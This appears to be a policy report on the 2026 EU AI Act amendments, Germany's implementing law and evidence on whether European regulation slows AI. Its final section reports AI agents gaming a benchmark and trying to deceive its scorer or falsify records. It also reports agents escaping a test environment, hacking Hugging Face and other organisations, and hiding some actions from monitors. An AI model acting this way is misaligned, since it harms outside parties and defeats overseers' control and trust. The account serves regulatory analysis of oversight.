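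The Omnibus made the Act stricter in one respect. In early 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok created millions of sexual deepfakes within days without the consent of the people shown. The Omnibus prohibits AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Companies may not offer a system designed to produce such content, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks adequate safeguards. Users may not use a system for that purpose. The ban covers particular uses and products, so companies may still develop models that are technically able to make such images.

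The amendments took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, while the original Act took more than three years. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that, to finish before August, legislators separated the AI part from a larger package on data and privacy law, which they are still negotiating. Although postponing a duty is much easier than designing one, the amendments show that European law can move quite fast when a deadline is close and most of the parties agree.

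### What changed for frontier developers

The 2026 amendments did not change the articles that define general-purpose models and set out their developers' duties. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic got no extra time to comply, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on schedule. The change to codes of practice is procedural. The Commission can no longer give a code general legal force, and it must now publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate.

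The Omnibus increases supervision of frontier companies. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some areas, including regulated products and policing. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its data and demand explanations from staff. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, or up to €5 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion.

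The Omnibus also requires adequate resources for the AI Office, whose powers have so far grown faster than its staff, but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget process.

The law that Merz's critics call a retreat loosened the rules for makers of industrial products and tightened supervision of the biggest AI companies. People who want governments to slow frontier AI lost almost nothing. The people whom high-risk systems affect directly, such as job applicants and factory workers, have the most reason to complain.

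### The argument over product rules

Besides objecting to overlapping laws and missing standards, Merz and the business associations fear that Germany, already behind the United States and China in AI, will lose its advantage in using AI in manufacturing. Kersting agrees that the advantage exists. He told Lüber that Europe has valuable industrial data and is learning faster than its rivals how to turn AI into concrete applications.

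But Kersting concludes that it would be negligent not to regulate AI sensibly, though he also warns against overregulation. He expects demand for reliable, well-regulated systems to grow. That is reasonable for a hospital or a car factory, where a faulty system is very expensive. It is less convincing for cheap software whose buyers can't judge its quality and don't bear the consequences of its mistakes, which is where regulation can help most.

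Some German businesses have commercial reasons for wanting the Act to work. *KI-MIG*, a statement by the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, calls for the rapid creation of capable supervisory authorities. The association's members sell safety tests, so they would gain from strict rules, but they also know how to assess machines.

Support for a delay extended beyond Germany. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause to the Act in June 2025. When the Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March 2026, 569 members voted in favour and 45 against, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Those in favour made up 89% of members who voted or abstained, far more than German influence could explain. Germany's particular contribution was to demand different treatment for industrial AI, which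 would benefit Germany more than most countries because it has so many machine builders.

France, one of Germany's two partners in 2023, still had Mistral, which kept developing general-purpose models. Italy, the other, passed a national AI law in September 2025 that named its supervisory authorities, ten months before Germany had such a law in force.

### Germany's implementing law

The AI Act applies directly in every member state, but each country has to decide who enforces it. Germany was due to do so by August 2025. An election early that year delayed the work, and the cabinet agreed on a draft law only in February 2026. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, passed it on 11 June (Bundesrat, *Gesetzesbeschluss des Deutschen Bundestages*, 2026). The Bundesrat, which represents the 16 states, approved it in July after an attempt to send it to a mediation committee failed (Pappelbaum, *KI-Aufsicht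 in Deutschland*, 2026).

The law makes the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulates telecoms and energy networks, the central supervisor. The agency also runs a complaints office, a centre that advises other authorities and a test environment where start-ups can try out AI systems. The financial regulator BaFin and other specialised bodies supervise AI in their own fields. A separate chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur, which is supposed to be independent, oversees sensitive uses such as policing and border control.

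Companies can also test high-risk systems under real conditions if the authority doesn't respond to their application within 30 days. The KI Bundesverband, an association of AI companies, praised this as a strong signal against delays in its comment on the draft, *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026). The rule is sensible if the authority has enough staff to read the applications, but otherwise risky tests could go ahead without review.

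The parties set out their positions in the responsible committee the day before the Bundestag's vote. The table draws on the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026).

| Party | Vote in committee | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU (Merz's Christian Democrats) | For | The law uses existing authorities instead of inventing new bureaucracy, and supervision and innovation are not opponents |
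| SPD | For | Researchers and civil society will advise parliament twice a year, and the government must review the system after 18 months |
| AfD (far right) | Against | The law costs €49 million a year, creates 43 posts and splits responsibility among 6 federal and 16 state authorities |
| Greens | Against | The law is late, and supervision lacks money, clear responsibilities and real independence |
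| The Left | Abstained | Supervision is overdue, but the independent chamber and the Bundesnetzagentur share their leadership |

The AfD and the Greens rejected the same bill for nearly opposite reasons, so the votes against it are a poor measure of German hostility to the AI Act. The Greens also proposed a 21-point resolution, whose demands included more staff, an independent advisory board and an end to AI-based biometric identification in public places. The Left supported the resolution and wanted the government to oppose any delay or weakening of AI rules in Brussels, but by then the government had already helped to negotiate one.

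The industry association Bitkom welcomed the result in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) as good news for companies that develop or use AI, because they now knew which authority was responsible for what. In February its president had been more guarded, saying in *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026) that the law would decide whether the AI Act became a project for innovation or for bureaucracy in Germany.

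No party's statement in the committee's report mentions frontier models or the speed of AI development. The parties had little reason to discuss either, since only the Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models. Germany's 43 new posts are for supervising AI systems in offices, factories and public authorities, and they outnumber the 36 people who evaluate the most capable models for the whole EU.

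## Evidence on whether European rules slow AI

German ministers and business associations defended the loosening of the AI Act partly by saying that European rules hold AI back. That could mean that Europeans get to use AI later, that Europe has fewer AI developers of its own, or that the world's most capable models advance more slowly. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others, since a chatbot released a year late in Germany, for example, may have been released on time in the United States.

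The AI Act is too new for good studies of its effects. Economists know much more about the effects of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. It requires companies to protect personal data, to have a legal basis such as consent for using it, and to correct or delete it on request. The GDPR also applies directly to AI, because it covers the personal data that developers use to train AI.

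### What data protection law did to European companies

In *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) compared venture capital deals in European and American technology companies before and after GDPR. They subtracted the change in the United States from the change in the EU, which isolates the law's effect if nothing else changed in only one of the two places. After GDPR took effect, the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States.

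The ventures most exposed to GDPR lost the most, which makes it more likely that the law was the cause. INFORMS (2021), the publisher of the original study, puts the decline at about 31% for ventures that rely heavily on data. Foreign investors also pulled back more than investors from the venture's own country. Their deals fell by 22% and their average deal size by 42%, compared with 12% and 28% for domestic investors.

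A relative decline can exaggerate the damage, though. If an American investor moves a deal from Paris to Boston, Europe loses one deal and the United States gains one, so the gap grows by two. This is less of a worry because Jia and colleagues found a similar gap between the EU and the rest of the world. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, also compared industries that use a lot of data with industries that use little, which removes the effect of any general shift of money away from Europe. Funding rounds with US investors but no European investors still fell by 19.2% in the data-heavy industries.

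This is a fairly good guide to what unclear AI rules could do to European AI start-ups, which are young, depend on data and often need American money. But the original study's data stop in April 2019, so it can't show whether investors came back once they understood the law. It also has little bearing on Google or OpenAI, which don't raise money in European venture rounds.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the number of new ones by 47.2%. Since nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed, the missing apps included some that would have become popular. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps.

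The figure for apps that disappeared is doubtful because Google was clearing outdated and low-quality apps out of its store at the time. On one day in late March 2018, about two months before GDPR applied, the store lost more than 116,000 apps. A drop that large in one day is more likely to come from Google deleting apps than from thousands of developers independently giving up. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps after GDPR, and the number had already been falling.

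The figure for new apps is more reliable, because releases also fell by half on Apple's store, where Google's clean-up can't have been the cause. But GDPR covers any app with European users, so there was no unaffected comparison group, and a maturing market might have attracted fewer new apps anyway. The result is relevant to small companies that build products on AI models. A few hundred euros in legal fees may lead a hobbyist to abandon an app, but they won't make a company that spends billions on training abandon a model.

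*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) examines how companies changed their use of data after GDPR, using seven years of records on tens of thousands of firms from a large cloud-computing provider. Two years after GDPR took effect, EU firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than comparable American firms. The researchers estimate that GDPR had the same effect as a 22% rise in the cost of data.

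Yet total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data is a small part of what most firms spend. Across all EU firms in the industries studied, the increase still comes to €18.1 billion a year. Data matters more to an AI developer than to a machine builder, so AI companies' costs could rise by well over 0.6%. The study also leaves out multinationals, which include all the frontier companies, and doesn't count products that firms never developed.

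These percentages don't apply directly to the AI Act. GDPR affects more than 20 million firms and makes personal data, an important input, more expensive, whereas the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models affect a few dozen developers and mostly require tests and documents. Under the AI Act too, though, uncertain rules probably deter investors, and small firms probably suffer more than large ones.

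### AI products that arrived late

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is the most systematic study of late releases. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the United Kingdom.

The dataset contains 68 delays and non-releases. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation and 9 to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main legal obstacle, especially for training on personal data and for models that handle images or sound. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. This doesn't rule out later delays, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during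 only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

Britain kept much the same data protection law after leaving the EU, and its regulator decided fairly quickly that Meta could train AI on its users' public posts. In the EU, the data protection authorities took months to agree on an opinion, which each national authority then had to interpret. Much of the extra delay in the EU therefore seems to come from slow and divided enforcement, which governments could fix without weakening privacy.

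Europeans have rarely had to wait for the very best model. The one exception in GovAI's data is Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 2024, whose web app arrived 71 days late, and even then European developers could use the model through an API from the first day. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies released no model to the public that came late to the EU. (In June 2026 Europeans lost access to Anthropic's two strongest models, but because of a US government order.)

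Most of the delays that made headlines involved consumer products. The table draws on TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, Euronews (2025), and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). It also uses two reports on Apple's new assistant, The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* and van Genabith's *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (2026).

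| Product | Delay in the EU | Law blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram | 18 months | GDPR |
| Google's AI Overviews (summaries above search results) | 9 months, and at first in only 8 countries | EU rules in general |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | Between 2 and 3 months | Unclear |
| Meta's Llama 4 models | Withheld at launch in April 2025 | EU rules in general |
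| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | About 5 months | Digital Markets Act |
| Apple's Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | At least 5 months | Digital Markets Act |

The Digital Markets Act is a competition law for the largest platforms and has nothing to do with the safety of AI models. In Taylor Wessing's review of cases from 2024, only OpenAI's involved the AI Act, and none of the Act's bans or duties applied at that time. Every product in the table except Siri AI came out in the United States before the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. A company may hold a product back because it expects a rule, but that is much harder to establish than a delay caused by a rule already in force.

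The companies' explanations should also be treated with some caution, because delaying a launch is a good way to bargain with regulators. The Digital Markets Act requires Apple to give competing assistants the same access to the iPhone as its own. Apple says this would let attackers hijack an assistant and steal personal data. The Commission refused Apple's offer to launch Siri AI in Europe while opening the phone to rivals over 18 months, through an intermediary called the Trusted System Agent.

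ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) sums up the result in its headline. Van Genabith reports that the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman sees the delay as an attempt to pressure the Commission. Many European policymakers have suspected American companies of this before, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Both sides could be partly right. Apple would have had no reason to wait without the law, but the length of the wait reflects its negotiating position as well as the work needed to comply.

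Delayed product launches are the best evidence that European rules slow the use of AI in Europe, but they don't show that Europeans are worse off overall. The consumer organisation BEUC and the privacy group noyb told TechRepublic that developers should build products that protect their customers. Some of the delays gave regulators time to insist on such protections.

### What compliance costs

Estimates of what companies spend on compliance vary widely, and there are no official statistics. Demirer and colleagues cite surveys in which GDPR cost between $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. Some figures come from consultancies such as Accenture, which earn money by helping companies comply. Companies that answer the surveys also have a reason to exaggerate, and may include work they should have done anyway, such as protecting their data from theft.

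Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. Of these, 85% named administrative burdens as a challenge of GDPR, 48% named additional costs and 36% named a lack of knowledge about the details. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. Some of the researchers were funded by the state government of Baden-Württemberg, which had no obvious interest in a particular answer. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it probably understates the damage.

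The best-known estimate of the AI Act's cost is €31 billion over five years. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, published it in 2021. The estimate relied on a figure of 17% in extra costs, taken from a study the Commission had paid for. CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on that study, objected that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies with no quality controls of their own. The estimate also predates the rules for general-purpose models and the 2026 amendments, so it is of little use today.

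Founders' complaints are easier to find than good data. In DW's *Europe's AI bosses sound warning on soaring compliance costs* (2024), the head of the AI music app Endel predicts that regulation will "stifle local development". He may be right about companies like his. A €1 million compliance bill is 10% of sales for a company that sells €10 million a year, but 0.001% for one that sells €100 billion. Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern for GDPR, which raised data costs less for larger firms.

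A rule that frontier companies hardly notice can still protect them from smaller competitors. Meyers and de Streel (2026) warn of this danger in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* but reject deregulation as a general solution. They think a rule's effect depends on its design. By imposing a single mobile phone standard, GSM, the EU helped Nokia and Ericsson become world leaders, but GDPR did not create the thriving European privacy technology industry that lawmakers had hoped for. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project behind the paper, but so did several national regulators. The paper's advice to be suspicious when large incumbents demand deregulation and younger firms oppose it hardly serves the two companies.

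### Other reasons why Europe lags

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that both sides of this argument now quote. He found that the EU had fallen behind the United States and China over two decades, largely because of its weak technology sector. He criticised the burden of regulation, including GDPR and the AI Act, but also blamed scarce capital, expensive energy and a divided market.

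Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, goes further and argues that digital regulation is not the main problem. European start-ups must deal with many languages and national laws, and they struggle to raise large sums. Harsh bankruptcy laws make failure expensive. The United States also attracts more foreign talent, and Bradford cites a study which found that 55% of America's billion-dollar start-ups had an immigrant founder.

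Her best argument concerns timing. According to a Jotwell review by the law professor Tal Zarsky, she argues that European and American digital rules did not differ much until 2010, and Europe had already failed to produce companies like Google and Amazon by then, so the rules can't have caused that failure. The reply is that some differences are older. Since 1996, for example, American law has protected online platforms from liability for what their users post. Even if strict rules did not create the gap, they could still be making it harder to close.

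Bradford's explanations also overlap with regulation more than she suggests. If GDPR drove away foreign investors, as Jia and colleagues found, then the rules caused part of Europe's shortage of capital. But the size of the gap supports her argument. She reports that American companies invest six times as much in AI as European ones. GDPR cut foreign investment in technology ventures by about 55%, if the drops in the number and size of deals are combined. Even if it cut all investment in European AI that sharply, the United States would still invest 2.7 times as much as a Europe without GDPR.

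Britain, Canada and Japan offer another rough test. All three are rich and have no equivalent of the AI Act, yet none has a frontier AI company of its own. (Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned.) If the Act were the main reason for Europe's lag, at least one of these countries ought to be doing much better.

The most obvious difference between European and American AI developers is money. *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* (Kaufmann, 2026) reports that Mistral raised about €1.7 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of nearly €12 billion. In the same month, Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, more than six times the money and about thirteen times the valuation. Anthropic was not the richest American developer.

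Computing capacity is just as unequal. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in Epoch's dataset, and China had 15%. The rest of the world, including all of Europe, shared the remaining tenth. Germany plans to expand its computing capacity, but it would start from a very low base.

Energy prices probably matter less than people think. According to Draghi, European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours. If each kilowatt-hour costs 10 cents more in Europe, the extra bill is about €88 million a year, while the site's chips and buildings cost billions. Expensive power is a reason to build data centres elsewhere, but European developers can rent computers abroad. Slow grid connections may be a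 bigger obstacle than the price.

Europe's divided market is partly a regulatory problem, though cutting rules doesn't always solve it. CERRE's *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025) blames fragmented and sometimes poor rules, an incomplete single market and inefficient institutions. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence told Kaufmann that Europe needs more capital, more data centres with the energy and chips to run them, stronger demand from local customers, and a single market with more uniform rules. A single EU law is better than 27 national ones, as long as national authorities apply it consistently.

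European rules therefore probably reduce the number of European AI developers, mostly by making investors cautious and imposing costs that weigh more on small firms. Nobody has measured by how much. Repealing the AI Act would barely ease the shortage of money and chips.

### Do European rules slow the frontier?

There is hardly any evidence that European rules slow frontier AI worldwide. GovAI's data can't show such a slowdown because they record when a finished model reached Europe, not when its developer could have trained it. Late releases could still slow research by reducing revenue, but the loss is small. If Europe provides 20% of a company's revenue, 11% of its releases are late, and each late release earns nothing in Europe for 71 days, the company loses about 0.4% of a year's revenue. The true loss would normally be smaller, since customers keep paying for the previous model.

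Frontier progress has not visibly slowed either. The steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss began about half a year after the duties for general-purpose models took effect. That makes a large slowdown unlikely, at least at OpenAI, but it can't rule out a small one, because nobody knows how fast the loss would have fallen without the rules.

The method Jia and colleagues used for GDPR doesn't work for the AI Act because it needs a comparison group the law doesn't affect, and all the leading Western developers sell in Europe. Chinese developers that stay out of the European market are a poor comparison, since they have fewer advanced chips and their own government's rules to follow.

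A better study would use the companies' internal records. Researchers would need to know when each training run was ready to start, when it started, and what caused any delay. They would also need to know how much staff time and computing power went into European compliance, excluding tests the company would have run anyway. They could then check whether this work had delayed the next model or had run alongside it. The AI Office can already demand some of these records when it checks compliance, though companies would want strict confidentiality.

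An experiment could show what a company would have done under other rules, which even good records can't fully show. When the AI Office introduces a new testing requirement, it could apply the requirement first to a random selection of models and to the others six months later. Researchers would compare the time between the end of one training run and the start of the next in the two groups. Because there are only a handful of frontier companies, the study would have to select models within each company, and it would take several years to detect a delay of a few weeks. It would also miss any effect on a whole company, for example if the requirement took engineers away from every project at once.

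## The agent incidents of summer 2026 and the European Commission's inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked outside systems, most seriously those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and can use tools, such as a computer's command line. Anthropic then discovered that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, but the EU AI Act largely exempts tests of unreleased models, so it is unclear how far the Commission can go.

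### What OpenAI's agents did

On 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and use security flaws in software by itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the attack involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning.

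Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they were supposed to use didn't give them a way in. They looked for ways to cheat, noticed that other agents were running in parallel, and set up a message board, which about 1,200 agents used over the next five days. Within hours they had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task, but they expected the scoring program to read their records and disqualify any that had cheated. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on deceiving the program or falsifying the records. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first day and passed.

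By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 700 agents were attacking Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the scoring program worked. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway.

The attack lasted until 13 July, and OpenAI failed to notice it for days, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* notes that Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently. Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* reports that Hugging Face did not know who the attacker was when it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI then admitted that its models were responsible.

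The known harm is unauthorised access and the cleanup that followed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company replaced the affected credentials, hired forensic specialists and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. By the end of July, OpenAI had found that the agents had reached more outside organisations than it first reported, including customers of other AI infrastructure services, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). Agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, Axios reports.

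OpenAI had some warning. Its technical report describes how agents had used the same internal software to communicate in May and had compromised it in early July, causing an outage. These two similar incidents make it harder to argue in any legal case that the risk was unforeseeable.

### What METR could and could not establish

METR found that the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others. One acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. METR also found that the agents were mostly trying to pass a test, not to gain power or money. This is reassuring in one way, but it is also worrying that such a trivial aim was enough to produce an attack by hundreds of agents.

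Three researchers did the work over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which METR itself describes as often unreliable. A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data. In about 7% of the records that METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. METR also could not explain why so many agents stopped early on 12 July.

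METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used free access to AI models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, and METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the text notes it. METR also admits that, while drafting and editing, it considered that the report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

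The bigger limitation is METR's scope. METR studied what the agents did, but did not assess how OpenAI investigated the attack or what OpenAI planned to change, and did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI and two independent research firms published their reports on the same day, 26 August. So the public has a fairly good account of the attack, but much less independent evidence on whether OpenAI took adequate precautions, which is what a regulator most needs to know.

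Many experts hope to supervise AI by reading the reasoning that models write down as they work. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, is pessimistic about this precaution. The agents wrote openly about the attack, so a person reading their reasoning could have spotted it. But noticing a problem in one record is much easier than raising the alarm in time across millions of them.

### Anthropic's incidents

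OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that Anthropic suspended all cybersecurity tests on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 earlier test runs. Six of those runs, about one in 23,500, had gone wrong, in three incidents. The models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed internal research model.

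Six runs are far less serious than a coordinated attack by 700 agents. But the earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic found it only when another company's accident gave it a reason to look. Other developers may well have had incidents they never noticed.

In an earlier incident, in spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send each other messages. OpenAI has reported this to the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when. The date matters because a late report would itself breach the Act.

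### From questions to a planned investigation

The Commission's response began with informal contact. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that Commission officials were already talking to both companies on 31 July. At about the same time, a critic quoted by Soares complained that Europe's response "has been silence". The Commission gained the power to investigate and impose fines on 2 August, and sent its first general round of questions to AI developers in late August.

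OpenAI and Anthropic also voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the Commission's demand on 9 October. The same day, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the Act's panel of independent scientists that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

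In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could begin in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was studying the replies. It has not concluded that either company broke the law.

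Nearly five months have passed since the attack. That is not especially slow for a regulator with a small staff, new powers and a complicated case, but AI is developing faster. Less than three months after the attack, two newer OpenAI models had nearly completed FrontierMath's hardest tier.

American authorities acted on a similar timetable but used older laws. The FBI became involved in the Hugging Face case in July. By the end of September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Bot Mutiny reports that the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October. A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

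American consumer protection and hacking laws don't depend on whether a company has released the model, so American investigators avoid the main legal problem in Brussels. But the FTC has to show that a company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly. Prosecutors in a hacking case usually have to prove intent, and nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face.

### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

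The Act applies mainly once a company places a model on the EU market or puts an AI system into service. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. Article 2(6) also exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Legislators wanted to leave researchers free to experiment and assumed that a model in a laboratory could do little harm to anyone outside it.

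Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks legislators never imagined that agents might escape from a test, and that it would be a stretch to say an escaping agent has been "put into service". Küsters also thinks the Hugging Face attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

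An anonymous Commission official disagreed, telling Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing but can do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. It also reports that the attack affected Hugging Face customers in the EU.

The comparison gives a good reason for having such a rule, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one. Placing a model on the market means supplying it to someone, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face. Article 2(8) withholds the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so an accidental escape fits it poorly.

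The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was already selling this model in Europe, as DIGITAL SME points out. Article 2(8) exempts only tests done before a model reaches the market, so it does not apply to a test of Sol in July. OpenAI therefore had to assess and reduce Sol's systemic risks under Article 55, and the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* lists models that "escape human control" as one such risk. According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act. This makes it harder to argue that the law is irrelevant, though a cautious company might notify the EU without accepting that it had to.

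The Act's duties also begin before release, as the duty to notify the Commission shows. Article 55 covers risks that come from developing a model. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which both companies have signed, more explicitly covers a model's whole life, including training and internal use. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

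But the Code is voluntary, and the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act itself. A promise in the Code can show what good practice is, but it can't remove an exemption in the law. The argument from a model's whole life cycle is therefore convincing for models that a company eventually sells, but much weaker for prototypes it never sells.

Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, deals with a company that uses its own model internally. It states that the duties should not apply to "purely internal processes" if these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Recitals guide judges but don't bind them. Taken together, the articles and the recital suggest roughly this:

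| Situation of the model | Example | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| On sale in the EU and still undergoing tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | Probably |
| Not yet released, but the company intends to sell it | A finished model in its last weeks of safety tests | Partly: the duty to notify applies, but other duties are in dispute |
| Never released, but essential to a product that customers use | A model that checks every answer a chatbot gives | Probably, under recital 97 |
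| Never released and used only for research | A prototype that runs experiments for AI researchers | Probably not, unless a court accepts the Commission's argument about escapes |

Timing is another difficulty, because the attack ended 20 days before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The duties themselves had applied since August 2025, but OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a fine for conduct in July would be retroactive. The Commission could avoid this argument by focusing on what OpenAI did afterwards, such as whether it had corrected its risk assessment of Sol by August.

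### Why the exemption matters for the pace of AI

Suppose a company finishes a model in January, gives it to its own researchers straight away and releases it in June. If the model doubles the speed of research, as Davidson thinks AI already has, the company does ten months' worth of research in those five months. A law that applies only once a model is released comes too late to affect any of that research. If the company never releases the model, the law may not apply to it.

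OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models. An internal research model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and another took part in Anthropic's incidents. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss also includes an unreleased model.

The exemption could give companies a reason to hide their progress. If duties apply only to released models, stricter duties make internal use more attractive. A company that has spent billions on training needs customers, but it can sell them a weaker model and keep the strongest for its own research. Strict release rules could then leave frontier development as fast as before while outsiders learn less about it.

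Recital 97 might narrow the gap without a new law. If AI writes much of the code for a company's products, the Commission could argue that the internal model is essential to providing them. The company would answer that human programmers or an older model could do the same work more slowly. Nobody knows how the Court of Justice would rule, and a case could last for years.

Deleting the exemption would be crude. It would extend the rules to the many small experimental models that developers train and mostly discard, and universities would need lawyers for ordinary research, though neither is the source of the problem. A duty limited to internal models above the systemic risk threshold would affect a few companies and leave nearly all other research alone.

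Someone would also need to check that companies follow such a rule. In the open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including figures on computing power and test results. Verification matters even more for internal models, because customers and independent researchers never see them.

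The clearest slowdown after the incidents came from OpenAI. It stopped developing and testing its advanced models, including Astra, for two weeks while it tightened security, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). That is about a thirteenth of the pause that the 2023 letter asked for, but unlike most delays before release, a halt in development can delay every later model. Anthropic's decision to suspend its cybersecurity tests had a different effect. A company that stops testing but keeps developing learns less about its models without slowing down.

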